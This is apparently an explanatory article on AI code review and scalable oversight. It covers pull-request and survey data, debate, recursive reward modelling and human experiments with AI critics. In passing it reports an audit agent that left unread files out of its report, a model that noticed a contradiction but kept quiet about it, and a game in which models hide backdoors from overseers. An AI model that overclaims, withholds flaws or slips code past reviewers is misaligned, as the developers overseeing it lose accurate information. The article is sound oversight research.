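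Tianzhou found that AI products posted over 60% of reviews by bots in early 2026, up from about 20% at the start of 2025. CodeRabbit alone posted 179,965 reviews in 30 days. These totals cover pull requests by any author, so they can't be combined with GitHub's figures to show how often AI now reviews code written by agents.

Public counts also miss most of the activity. The six agents that Amplifying lists account for roughly 4 million marked pull requests a month, out of GitHub's 110 million. GitHub's total generally includes private repositories, which hold about 82% of the source code on the site, according to Heise's *GitHub*. Companies may review agents' code more strictly than hobbyists do, or they may have automated more of the process.

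### What a missing record shows about human attention

Duma and colleagues found a human comment on only 16% of agent-authored pull requests, but people may have read some of the others too. A developer can read a change closely, find nothing wrong and merge it without commenting. Duma and colleagues acknowledge this, but count such pull requests as unreviewed because they can't tell them from ones that nobody read.

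By their count, 69% of human-authored pull requests had no human comment. Studies that also count formal reviews, which include silent approvals, find much more human involvement. In *On Autopilot?*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) examined 174,567 human-authored pull requests from AIDev's popular projects and found that only 19.8% of the merged ones had no comment or review from anyone but their creator. The two samples aren't identical, but the difference is so large that counting only comments probably misses more than half of the human review in these projects.

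Gao and colleagues found that when a person submitted an agent's work from their own account, 79.0% of the merged pull requests had no comment or review from anyone else. Among newcomers to a project, whose code projects normally have more reason to check, the figure was 87% for those using an agent and 23% for those working without one. Gao and colleagues suspect that people give agents the easy jobs, but they did not test this.

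Only 1.3% of pull requests opened by an agent's own account closed without a human comment or review. Part of this large difference comes from how comments are classified. When a developer gives Copilot a task and comments on the resulting pull request, the comment counts as another person's if Copilot's account opened the pull request, but as the author's own if the developer's account did.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) shows that counting the developer who ran an agent as an independent reviewer can reverse a result. The study followed 2,860 repositories with pull requests from both agents and humans. In the average project, the only person in the discussion was the author, or the developer who had run the agent, on 40.1% of agent-authored pull requests and 21.5% of human-authored ones. Someone else took part on 25.4% of the agent-authored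 pull requests and 48.0% of the human-authored ones. By that measure, agents' code gets about half as much independent review. But if the developer who ran the agent counts as an independent reviewer, the figure for agents' code rises to 65.5%, well above the 48.0% for human code.

Both readings have some merit. The developer didn't write the code, so they can look at it with fresh eyes. But they did write the request, and if they never thought about strangers' invoices when asking for the page, they may not think about them when checking it. A second developer may notice a problem that the first one missed.

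The trend over time is more encouraging. Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of merged agent-authored pull requests with no human review, even by the developer who ran the agent, fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026. For human-authored pull requests, it stayed at about 14%. The median time before agents' pull requests were merged also rose, from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two or three hours in early 2026. If a pull request is merged after 20 minutes, nobody can have spent longer than that reading it, although the developer may have read the code before it was opened. A longer wait may only mean that the developer was busy with something else.

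In more recent data from AI projects, people still review but write less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) covers merged pull requests from 224 organizations up to June 2026. Someone other than the author had formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI use, the same as in early 2024. The rate for pull requests with signs of AI use was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues weighted contributors equally.

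Human comments per thousand lines fell much further, to 36% of the early 2024 level for pull requests with signs of AI use and 46% for the rest. Over the same period, the amount of code the median regular contributor submitted nearly tripled. Bodkin and colleagues interpret the drop in comments as a sign of reduced attention, which seems the most likely explanation. AI reviewers may also have made some of the remarks that people used to make.

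None of these counts shows whether an AI review helped anyone judge the code. Scalable oversight needs a person as well as an AI reviewer, and both would normally leave a record. In the popular projects that Duma and colleagues studied, AI and people both commented on 12% of agent-authored pull requests. Even for those pull requests, the counts don't show whether the person read the AI's comments before deciding or just told the agent to deal with them.

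## Surveys and interviews: who developers say is checking the code

Surveys can cover work at private companies and developers who read code without commenting, which public pull requests don't show. But the answers depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. In a survey published in November 2026, nearly half of respondents said their organizations have coding agents review the code those agents wrote. Far more (82%) said developers still manually review most or all AI-written code.

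### Agents that review their own code

LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe for its *AI Code Review Report 2026*, and 325 of them completed the whole survey. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI reviewer, sponsored the report. In *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, Kerner (2026) writes that 47% of respondents said their organizations rely on coding agents to review code those agents wrote.

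This is a share of respondents, which can differ widely from the share of pull requests that agents review. A respondent could say yes if one team had switched on self-review for one project, or if the whole company used it for everything. Suppose 100 people from 100 equally busy companies answer, and 47 say yes. If agents at those 47 companies review one in ten of their own pull requests, that is 4.7% of all agent-written pull requests across the 100 companies. If they review all of them, the share is 47%, or more if those companies use agents more than the others.

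The nearest count from public repositories is much lower, but the two figures don't contradict each other. In Selvanayagam and Ghaleb's data, the product that wrote the code also reviewed it on about 7.4% of agent-authored pull requests.

Kerner paraphrases the question, which leaves some doubt about what people agreed to. "Rely on" could mean that the agent's review is the only one, or just that it happens. The agent might review its work in the same conversation, in a fresh session, or through a separate reviewing agent.

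In an earlier 2026 survey, LeadDev found that 28% of respondents used AI tools for code review, up from 17% in 2025. The 28% figure describes what respondents use themselves, while the 47% figure describes what their organizations rely on, so the difference between them shouldn't be read as growth.

### How closely people read

Of the respondents, 47% reported self-review and 82% reported manual review. If the same people answered both questions, at least 29% of them reported both. At those organizations, both an agent and a person review the code, as scalable oversight calls for.

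Manual reviewers don't always understand what they are approving. Only 26% of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Another 58% said they understood the intent but not every detail, and 11% said they were mostly checking that the code ran and passed its tests. Just 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the rest of the system.

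When an AI reviewer flags a problem, 74% of respondents always or usually have a person verify it. This protects them against false alarms but not missed defects, such as a breach of the shop's unwritten seven-year rule. Few organizations would notice such misses later, since only 22% of respondents said theirs tracks defects that reach users, and 24% said theirs tracks no code review metrics.

In CodeRabbit's survey, 45% of respondents said review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in software delivery. 38% said reviews had become slower since they adopted AI, while 25% said they had become faster. CodeRabbit has a commercial interest in these results. Other surveys found similar results, but the companies behind them also sell programming tools. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery*, describes a JetBrains report that found similar pressure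 on reviews.

Only 14% of LeadDev's respondents said their organizations have clear standards for reviewing AI-generated code and apply them consistently. Another 42% said theirs apply guidelines inconsistently, and 42% said each team decides for itself. CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that most of the company's own low-risk changes go out without human review. Engineers who ship risky changes without asking for a review lose this freedom until their record improves, he said.

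### Trust and checking in larger surveys

Sonar's *2026 State of Code Developer Survey report* draws on 1,149 online responses from professional developers worldwide, collected in October 2025. Sonar sells software that scans code for faults, and it recruited some respondents from its own user community. In the survey, 96% of developers did not fully trust AI-generated code, but only 48% always verified it before committing.

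The 96% is less striking than it sounds, since it includes anyone with the slightest doubt, and few programmers would fully trust a colleague's code or their own. Together, the two figures imply that, if everyone answered both questions, at least 48% of developers don't fully trust AI-written code but sometimes commit it unchecked. Some of them may expect a reviewer to check it later. Sonar also found that 38% thought AI code took more effort to review than a colleague's.

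Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, runs a larger annual survey. In the 2026 edition, 83% of respondents used at least one AI tool at work, but only 6.6% trusted AI output for many tasks including important decisions, according to Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026). Anyone can take part, so the respondents are not a random sample of developers, as Our World in Data points out.

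In Stack Overflow's survey, 49.7% of respondents used AI to understand or get started on a new codebase. In the recorded sessions, 18.2% of prompts asked about existing code or behaviour. These figures can both be true because a developer who asks one such question a month counts the same in the survey as one who asks fifty a day.

### What reviewers want before they start

Reviewing a pull request takes time even if it is rejected, so reviewers also have to decide which ones deserve a close look. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, asked 239 people from 31 countries how they handle pull requests that they believe AI largely wrote. Nearly half had reviewed more than 40 of these. The researchers recruited respondents by emailing developers from popular open-source projects, some known to receive agents' work, and by advertising on LinkedIn.

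Before they would begin a review, 66.5% of respondents wanted the automated tests to pass, 56.9% wanted a clear description, and 41.8% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. Only 19.2% applied the same conditions regardless of who wrote the code. The most common reason for postponing or skipping a review was a vague, generic AI-written description (64.9%), followed by a very large change that nobody had split up and a change in behaviour without tests (51.0% each).

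Rahman and colleagues asked respondents how likely they were to accept a change without requesting further explanation if it had passed its tests. For restructuring that should leave the program's behaviour unchanged, 52.3% were likely to accept a person's work and 19.7% AI's. For security-sensitive code, the figures fell to 8.4% and 5.4%. The invoice page is security-sensitive, but a reviewer who sees only "let customers download past invoices" may not realize it.

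A companion paper, *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), compares how the same 239 people said they judge the two kinds of pull request:

| Answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust in the code | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Approves mainly once tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approves mainly once they can reason through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
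| Approves and records the doubt if one part can't be verified in time | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Blocks the change if one part can't be verified in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |

With AI-written code, reviewers say they rely less on tests and more on their own reasoning. Some also distrust anything a model writes in support of its code. "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code," one wrote. An AI reviewer's critique is also LLM-generated evidence, so a reviewer who holds this view may ignore it or redo the review themselves.

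The real differences may be smaller than these answers suggest. Respondents always answered about human-written code first and AI-written code second, which encouraged them to contrast the two. Rahman and colleagues also describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues, in which 385 developers decided whether to accept code revisions labelled as written by a person or by AI. The label had no statistically supported effect, while more complex code led developers to accept more incorrect revisions. The experiment is better evidence of the label's effect alone, but its developers judged single revisions, and real AI-written pull requests also tend to lack an author who can explain them.

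In a study with Lund University, JetBrains worked with 17 practitioners to design a tool for reviewing AI-written changes, then surveyed another 43 professionals. JetBrains' *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (2026) concludes that the hard part is knowing where to trust the code. A reviewer may know that a colleague is strong on databases and careless about login code, but every line from a model appears equally confident. Similarly, 68% of LeadDev's respondents said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need deeper scrutiny. An AI reviewer could point out the risky parts, but a person who checks only those parts is trusting it about the rest of the code.

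### Who is responsible

LeadDev asked who is accountable if one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Of the answers Kerner reports, the most common was the person who requested the change, at 48%, while 14% chose the person who approved it. GitHub's rule that whoever presses the merge button is responsible doesn't cover this case, because no person presses the button.

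Respondents to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* also looked for a responsible person behind the agent. "I am reviewing the submitter's work, not the model's output," one wrote. The researchers asked how reviewing AI-written code felt different from reviewing code that had taken a person real effort. In 78 of the 128 usable answers, respondents said AI use was acceptable if the submitter visibly understood the change and could explain and check it. In 58, they described pull requests with little human work behind them as something to audit, with less teaching and discussion.

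Using an AI reviewer can also weaken responsibility on the reviewer's side. Rahman and colleagues describe a study by Alami and colleagues, based on 16 interviews and a set of simulated reviews, which found that ordinary peer review turns one person's responsibility into a shared one. A model that takes the reviewer's place can't share responsibility in the same way. If it misses a fault that later shows customers strangers' invoices, the developer can't expect it to answer for the mistake.

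### Letting AI check and fix the code

Rahman and colleagues asked reviewers an open question about which practices they had adopted or dropped since AI-written pull requests became common. Only 18 of the 200 substantive answers (9.0%) mentioned using AI to review or sort these pull requests, typically so that people could concentrate on design and risk. This is far below LeadDev's 47%, but people answering an open question mention only what comes to mind, so the true share is probably well above 9%. Rahman's sample also leans towards open-source projects, while LeadDev asked about organizations.

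The questionnaire also asked when respondents would let an agent propose fixes for review comments, but *Who Pays the Review Cost?* reports no separate result for that question. The closest evidence comes from suggestions for team rules. In 16 of 171 answers, respondents wanted better control over how agents work, and one described adding a note to the agent's instructions whenever a review comment led to a meaningful change. These answers don't show how many reviewers would trust an agent to repair its own code.

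### Where answers and records disagree

In LeadDev's survey, 82% of respondents reported manual review of most or all AI-written code. Public records seem to show less human review, though the counts depend heavily on whether they include approvals without comments and reviews by the developer who ran the agent. Amplifying found a human reviewer on only 45.5% of 268 merged agent-authored pull requests in August 2026, and Duma and colleagues found human comments even less often.

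Other causes would make the survey figures too high. Developers may not want to admit merging code they hadn't read, and someone who skimmed a change may sincerely call that a review. Managers may describe the company's policy when asked about practice. LeadDev's earlier survey found that 57% of organizations required people to review all AI-generated code, but a requirement doesn't show that anyone followed it. Answers also vary with the respondent's job. In Atlassian's 2026 survey, engineering leaders reported spending more time managing and correcting AI output than developers did, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026).

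The choice of respondents also matters. One group that Rahman and colleagues emailed was developers who had posted at least one review comment, which excludes people who only merge without commenting. Respondents may also have given the answer that seemed more acceptable. Only 12.6% said they would close a newcomer's pull request that looked like unedited AI output, although closing such requests is the most common countermeasure in projects' written policies. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that this bias may partly explain the gap.

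Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written code, yet Duma and colleagues found fewer substantive human comments on it. In the companion paper, respondents ranked eight review activities by how much time they spent on each. They ranked running the code higher and writing feedback lower for AI-written code. This might explain the difference, because a reviewer who works this way could check more and comment less. But the rankings don't measure total review time, so someone who spent half as long on AI-written code could have given the same answers.

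## Theory: why a critic could help a person oversee stronger systems

Surveys and public records don't settle whether an AI reviewer's comments make people better judges of code. Years before AI reviewers were common, AI safety researchers argued that such comments should. People can't reliably judge some of the work that AI systems do. But pointing out a flaw in that work can be easier than producing flawless work, and a person can check a specific claimed flaw even if they would never have found it. Critiques should therefore let people judge work that they couldn't judge alone.

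### Testing the argument on code

Companies train models partly on people's ratings of their answers. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) warn that if raters don't check carefully, a model may learn to give answers that look good but contain flaws that people tend to overlook. The invoice page from the first section worked for the customer who tested it, so a hurried rater would probably have approved it. Training on that approval would have rewarded the model for leaving out the ownership check.

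Any experienced developer can understand that fault once they see it, so those who missed it lacked time or attention rather than ability. Safety researchers worry more about work that people couldn't judge even with plenty of time, and everyday code review only partly tests that case.

Complexity theory, which studies how hard problems are for computers, offers some support for the idea that finding flaws is easier than avoiding them. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. Finding such a route can take enormous computation, but anyone can quickly check a proposed one. Similarly, a reviewer can prove that a program is flawed with one input that makes it fail, while writing a flawless program requires handling every input correctly.

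Checking an answer can also be harder than producing one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that producing an answer gets easier as the number of correct answers grows, because any one of them will do. A careful developer can write a simple login page that they know to be safe. A reviewer has to deal with whatever the agent wrote, and deciding whether a 5,000-line login system is safe may be much harder.

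How easily a person can check a claimed flaw depends on the evidence that comes with it. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) defines a critique as a claim plus a witness, which is evidence sufficient for someone to evaluate the claim. A critique is valid if a given checker upholds it using a given amount of time and effort. In the shop, the claim is that customers can read other customers' invoices, and the witness is a request from one customer that returned another's invoice.

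*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) includes a critique that is nearly as easy to check. ChatGPT had written a function that was supposed to open only files inside a folder called "/safedir", but it just checked whether the file's path started with those characters. According to the critique, a file in a folder with a similar name would also pass, which a developer can confirm by trying "/safedir-old".

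Other critiques are specific but can't be checked in a reasonable time. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* warns that people may struggle to validate obscure claims. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) describes an AI reviewer that rejected a correct answer to a geometry problem by citing a real theorem about circles. The model that had solved the problem then changed its answer from 17 to 7. A person who didn't know the theorem might have accepted the objection too.

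### Omissions and unstated intent

Code can be wrong because something is missing from it. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) lists leaving part of the specification unimplemented as one of four main causes of coding agents' failures. A critic can turn an omission into a checkable claim if it has something to compare the code with. The reviewer in the shop noticed the missing ownership check because four other places in the codebase had one.

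Critiques can also omit flaws, and omissions are harder to deal with. A person can confirm that a flaw exists from one failing input, but no evidence that short would confirm that there are no more. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) examined a security audit by an agent running GPT-5.6-terra. The agent opened 75 of 100 files, and its report listed what it had covered without mentioning the other 25. It found two of the four planted defects. All four were in files it had read in full, so a list of the unread files wouldn't have led anyone to the two it missed.

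Flaws that depend on unstated intent are harder still to catch. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that without a separate specification, an AI reviewer checks the code against itself rather than against what somebody wanted. It therefore can't catch a breach of the lawyers' unwritten seven-year rule. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that a reviewer may also infer constraints that nobody set. For example, it might insist that customers may download only invoices they have paid.

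The critic can still help by questioning the request. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, a critique can simply claim that a question is ambiguous or underspecified, or that an answer leaves out too much for anyone to check it. If the critic asks how far back "past invoices" should go, the developer may remember the lawyers' rule. The developer then supplies the missing knowledge, and the critique only prompts them to use it.

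### Debate

A critique can be wrong, and so can an objection to the critique. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed letting two AI systems trade objections until a person can judge the exchange. Both systems see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. One system wins only if the other loses, so training should teach each to expose the other's errors.

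The proposal rests on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that experiments are needed to find out whether this holds in a particular setting. They also give a mathematical result about perfect players, and an example that makes it easier to understand.

Suppose two AI systems, Alice and Bob, disagree about what a program will have computed after a million steps. The judge can't follow a million steps but can check one. Alice states what the computer's memory contains at the end and halfway through. If her final answer is wrong, at least one half contains an error, and Bob says which. Alice then states what the memory contains in the middle of that half, and they repeat the process. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge checks. The method works only for programs that involve no randomness.

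In the general result, the judge is any procedure that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time doesn't explode as questions get longer. Irving and colleagues write H(q, x, y) = 1 when the judge accepts answer x to question q after hearing reply y. With one answer and one reply, Alice can win if

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1

For code review, q is the request, x is the code and y is a critique. Code passes if no critique of it succeeds. With more rounds of debate, perfect players can settle harder questions. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, they can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with an amount of memory that also grows polynomially, however long it takes.

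Real debaters are not perfect. Irving and colleagues tested debate only in a small experiment with images of handwritten digits, in which two programs revealed pixels to a simple classifier that judged the debate. The classifier's accuracy was 59.4% when it saw six pixels chosen without a debate and 88.9% when the debaters chose the six.

Irving and colleagues also note that debate needs evidence that the debaters can't fake. Nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the coin stays hidden. Likewise, two AI reviewers could argue at length about whether the shop has the seven-year rule, but a judge who didn't already know would have no way to decide.

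A dishonest debater can also hide an error among many claims. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) tries to solve this obfuscated arguments problem, in which a debater splits a question into parts and answers one wrongly, but neither side can feasibly find out which. The opponent may know that something is wrong but can't identify the error. An agent could do something similar by justifying a code change with 200 claims about how files interact.

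In the proposed remedy, the opponent estimates how likely each part is to be right instead of solving it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives a simpler set of rules with a stronger guarantee. Both methods work only for problems that are stable enough, which roughly means that small errors about the parts don't change the overall answer. Security problems may often fail this condition, because one missing check can make a whole system unsafe.

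These theorems also have little bearing on today's AI reviewers. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) explains that debate theory guarantees accurate supervision only once the debaters have been trained to convergence on the weaker judge's verdicts. Telling two AI products to argue over a pull request doesn't meet that condition. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that theorists should make learning central to debate theory, whereas earlier work concentrated on which answers a debate can certify.

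### Recursive reward modelling

Leike and colleagues proposed using one AI system to help train the next. In ordinary reward modelling, a person rates an agent's results, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the agent trains to get high predicted ratings. In the recursive version, an assistant trained on an easier job helps the person rate a more capable agent, which can then help the person rate another.

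One proposed example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading each novel in full would take a person too long, so assistants summarize the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. For software, the assistant could be a critic that helps a person rate a coding agent's programs. The coding agent might later help the same person rate designs for whole systems.

Between them, the assistants have to cover every aspect of the work. Leike and colleagues warn that if nobody assesses some aspect, training may push the new agent in an arbitrary direction on it. Suppose the assistants check tests, speed and style but not who can see which data. Training would then not reward the agent for protecting customers' invoices, and an agent that neglected this might even score better. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could list what to check while another looks for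 gaps in the list.

They leave open whether mistakes accumulate from one agent to the next. An error in the ratings can affect everything the next agent writes, including its help with later ratings, so more is at stake than in ordinary code review, where a missed defect affects one program.

### Sandwiching experiments

To find out whether any of these methods works, researchers need to know when the overseer is wrong, which is difficult if the task is too hard for people to judge. In 2021, Cotra proposed choosing a task on which a model's ability is sandwiched between that of ordinary participants and that of experts. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who then assess how well they did.

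Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, using multiple-choice questions whose known answers took the place of the experts. One set, MMLU, is mostly questions from school, university and professional exams. The other, QuALITY, has questions about stories of around 5,000 words, which participants could consult for only five minutes. Participants could chat with the model however they liked.

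| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People with the model beat both people alone and the model alone, which scalable oversight requires. But each result comes from only four people answering 100 questions. Bowman and colleagues excluded one participant from each group for doing better unaided than the model did. They also revealed the right answer after each question, so participants could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. People overseeing a system on questions whose answers are uncertain would not get that feedback.

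The model raised people's confidence more than their accuracy. On MMLU, average confidence rose from 54% to 80% while accuracy rose from 57% to 75%, so people went from slightly underconfident to somewhat overconfident. When the group's combined answer had the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. Participants sometimes accepted false claims because the model made them sound plausible.

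A sandwiching experiment on code might ask junior developers to judge an agent's changes with an AI reviewer's help, then have senior engineers who know the system check their verdicts. An important difference from Bowman's question-answering tests is that developers often know things about their project that the model doesn't, whereas Bowman's participants mostly lacked knowledge that the model had.

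### Recognizing a flaw without stating it

A critique can't help anyone with a flaw that the critic noticed but didn't mention. Saunders and colleagues devised a way to measure this problem by comparing a model's ability to write answers, to tell good answers from bad ones, and to explain what is wrong with them. They express all three abilities in terms of the quality of the resulting answers:

- G, for generator, is the average quality of the model's answers.
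- D, for discriminator, is the average quality if the model writes several answers and then picks the one it rates best.
- C, for critique, is the average quality if the model writes several answers and critiques them, and a person's assessment of how serious the flaws are decides which answer to pick.

In their main results, the model wrote two answers each time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of a model's attempts at the invoice page are sound. G is then 60%. If attempts are independent, at least one of two will be sound 84% of the time (1 − 0.4 × 0.4), so no method of choosing between them can do better than that. Say that the model's own choice is sound 78% of the time and the choice based on critiques is sound 70% of the time. The three gaps are:

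generator-discriminator gap = D − G = 18 points

generator-critique gap = C − G = 10 points

critique-discriminator gap = D − C = 8 points

The generator-critique gap measures how much choosing with the critiques improves on taking the first answer. The critique-discriminator gap measures how much better the choice would have been if the critiques had conveyed everything the model could tell about the two pages.

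Saunders and colleagues found a positive critique-discriminator gap when models summarized texts, and it didn't shrink as the models got more capable. Critiques were also worse than the model's direct judgement at telling honest summaries from deliberately misleading ones. But the gap was negative for adding numbers and for a reading test. Saunders and colleagues suspect this is because a person, or a program standing in for one, checked whether each critique was valid, while the discriminator's judgements had no such check.

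Those models are long out of date, but later ones have also identified problems without reporting them. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1 a problem about yarn with contradictory quantities. The model identified the contradiction in the problem during its internal reasoning and chose an interpretation, but its final answer didn't clearly mention the contradiction. If a coding agent did this with an ambiguous request, the developer would have no reason to question its interpretation.

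A critic could also outperform a discriminator that learned from people's labels. Saunders and colleagues imagine a common security hole that nobody has discovered. People would label code with the hole as safe, and a model trained on those labels would learn to do the same. But a critic that described the hole might convince people that the code was unsafe, because they could verify the hole once they knew where to look.

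A model can also reject bad code for the wrong reason. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests separately whether a model can tell that a solution is flawed and whether it can identify the flaw. Its Python data include arguments that correctly call a program flawed but misidentify the flaw. A developer who relied on one of these would rightly reject the code but might then fix the wrong thing.

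### When the overseer is much weaker

Even if critiques help today, they may help less as AI systems move further ahead of whoever is checking them. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this by having AI models of different abilities play games in which one side oversees and the other tries to get past it. They gave each model Elo ratings, as in chess. If the overseer's rating at a game is G and its opponent's is H, then

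P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G) / 400))

A player rated 400 points below its opponent should win about 9% of the time. Each model also has a general rating, taken from a website where people compare chatbots' answers. General ability may matter a lot in one game and hardly at all in another, so Engels and colleagues measured how ratings in each game rose with general ability.

In the debate game, two models argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and a judge then picked a side without seeing the source text. More capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at defeating the judge. This pattern held on three of the four sets of 20 questions. This is encouraging for oversight because it suggests a good judge might cope with very persuasive debaters.

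Engels and colleagues estimate that debate would succeed 51.7% of the time if the system were 400 points above its overseer in general ability. Their estimates for the other three games range from 9.4% to 13.5%. The debate result is barely better than guessing, because a judge who picks a side at random is right 50% of the time. A random player almost never wins the other games, so the gap between the estimates doesn't show that debate is four or five times as effective.

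In another game, which is closer to code review, a model hides a backdoor in a short program and the overseer has to determine whether the program contains one. The estimate for this game is 10.0%. More capable attackers did better because more of their backdoors worked, not because working backdoors were harder to spot. The game is therefore weak evidence that code from more capable models is harder to review.

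All of these estimates also go beyond the data, because the most and least capable models differed by only 274 points and nobody observed a 400-point gap. The overseers were also models rather than people, who may respond differently to a debate, as the title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) indicates.

Engels and colleagues also consider closing a large gap in stages, with each trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, much as in recursive reward modelling. Every stage has to succeed, so if each of three stages succeeds 90% of the time, the whole chain succeeds only 73% of the time. More stages can still help because each has a smaller gap to close, and the 51.7% figure for debate already assumes the best number of stages.

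### What a second reviewer adds

If one critic misses many defects, a developer can add another. The chance that both miss a given defect is

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses given A misses)

The last term determines how useful the second reviewer is. Suppose a program has 100 defects and two reviewers find 50 each:

| How their finds relate | Found by both | Found by at least one | Missed by both | P(B misses given A misses) |
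|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 25 | 75 | 25 | 50% |
| Half of all finds shared | 33 | 67 | 33 | 67% |
| Identical | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100% |

If the reviewers are independent, B finds half of the 50 defects that A missed, which brings the total to 75. In the middle row, the reviewers find U defects in total, and half of those are found by both. Adding 50 and 50 counts these U / 2 defects twice, so 100 = U + U / 2, and U is about 67. If the reviewers find exactly the same defects, B adds nothing.

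A formula from survey statistics converts such overlap into an equivalent number of independent reviewers. For k reviewers whose errors have an average correlation of r,

equivalent number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

In the middle row, r is one third, so the two reviewers are worth 1.5 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applied the same formula to a panel of nine AI judges and found that they were worth 2.18 independent ones. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes grow more alike as the models improve. If so, adding reviewers will help less with the systems that most need oversight.

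Even different reviewers can miss many errors between them. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), the combined reports of several reviewers matched only 56.7% of the planted errors.

The calculation also applies to the author and a single reviewer. Any defect in finished code is one that the author failed to prevent or notice, so the relevant rate is how often the reviewer misses defects of that kind. Tests with planted defects may not measure this rate, because the planted defects are not the author's own mistakes. A model that is good at finding other people's bugs could still miss many of its own.

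### Agreement that adds no information

If a reviewer shares the author's misunderstanding, its approval can make a developer more confident without giving them any reason to be. Suppose a developer thinks a change has an 80% chance of being sound, or odds of 4 to 1, and an AI reviewer approves 90% of sound changes and 30% of flawed ones. Approval is three times as likely for a sound change as for a flawed one, so it raises the odds to 12 to 1, or about 92%.

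But suppose that any flaw in the change would come from the author misreading the request, and that the reviewer would misread it in the same way. The reviewer would then approve 90% of flawed changes too. Its approval would be equally likely whether or not the change was flawed, so the developer should stay at 80%. A developer who doesn't know about the shared misreading will still go up to 92%.

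In the shop, the agent might take "past invoices" to mean all past invoices and write a test in which a customer downloads one from ten years ago. A reviewer running the same model reads the request the same way and approves. The developer now has code, a passing test and a favourable review, all based on the same misreading. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* found that agents rely on their own tests, even though those tests barely lower the chance of missing something.

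A reviewer can give the same false reassurance by following the author's reasoning too closely. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, the weakest reviewer often restated the author's argument in polished language and declared it correct. It once approved an answer of 6 to a problem whose correct answer was 133.

Longer discussion between models doesn't necessarily solve this. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) starts from a mathematical model in which agents read one another's answers and update their beliefs. On average, their belief in the right answer doesn't change, no matter how many rounds there are. It rises only if each agent also criticizes what it reads and those criticisms tend to favour the truth.

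## Experiments with people: do AI critiques help reviewers find faults?

The theory predicts that people will find more flaws with an AI critic's help, and in OpenAI's experiments of 2022 and 2024 they did. But people who reviewed code with OpenAI's critic found about as many problems as the critic found alone, and they mainly helped by removing some of its false alarms. In another experiment, professional developers who started from an AI review found no more of the planted faults than developers who worked without one. Fact-checking experiments show that an AI's mistaken verdict can make people less accurate than they would be alone.

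### Planted flaws in summaries

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues tested whether a model's critiques help people find faults in summaries. Participants read a question about a story or article, such as what its setting is, and a short summary that answered it. They listed as many faults in the summary as they could, reading only as much of the original text as they needed. In the assisted condition, they also saw up to eight of the model's critiques, which they could copy with a click and edit.

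Some of the summaries contained a flaw that the writer had deliberately made hard to notice. When the writer later checked, participants had found the flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% of the time without. Each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

Participants who see a list of critiques might copy the bad ones along with the good, so their other critiques were also judged for validity. Of these, 71% were judged valid with assistance and 73% without. Assisted participants reported more valid faults per summary (0.96 against 0.62) and took only slightly longer. They copied most of their critiques from the model and edited 15.3% of those.

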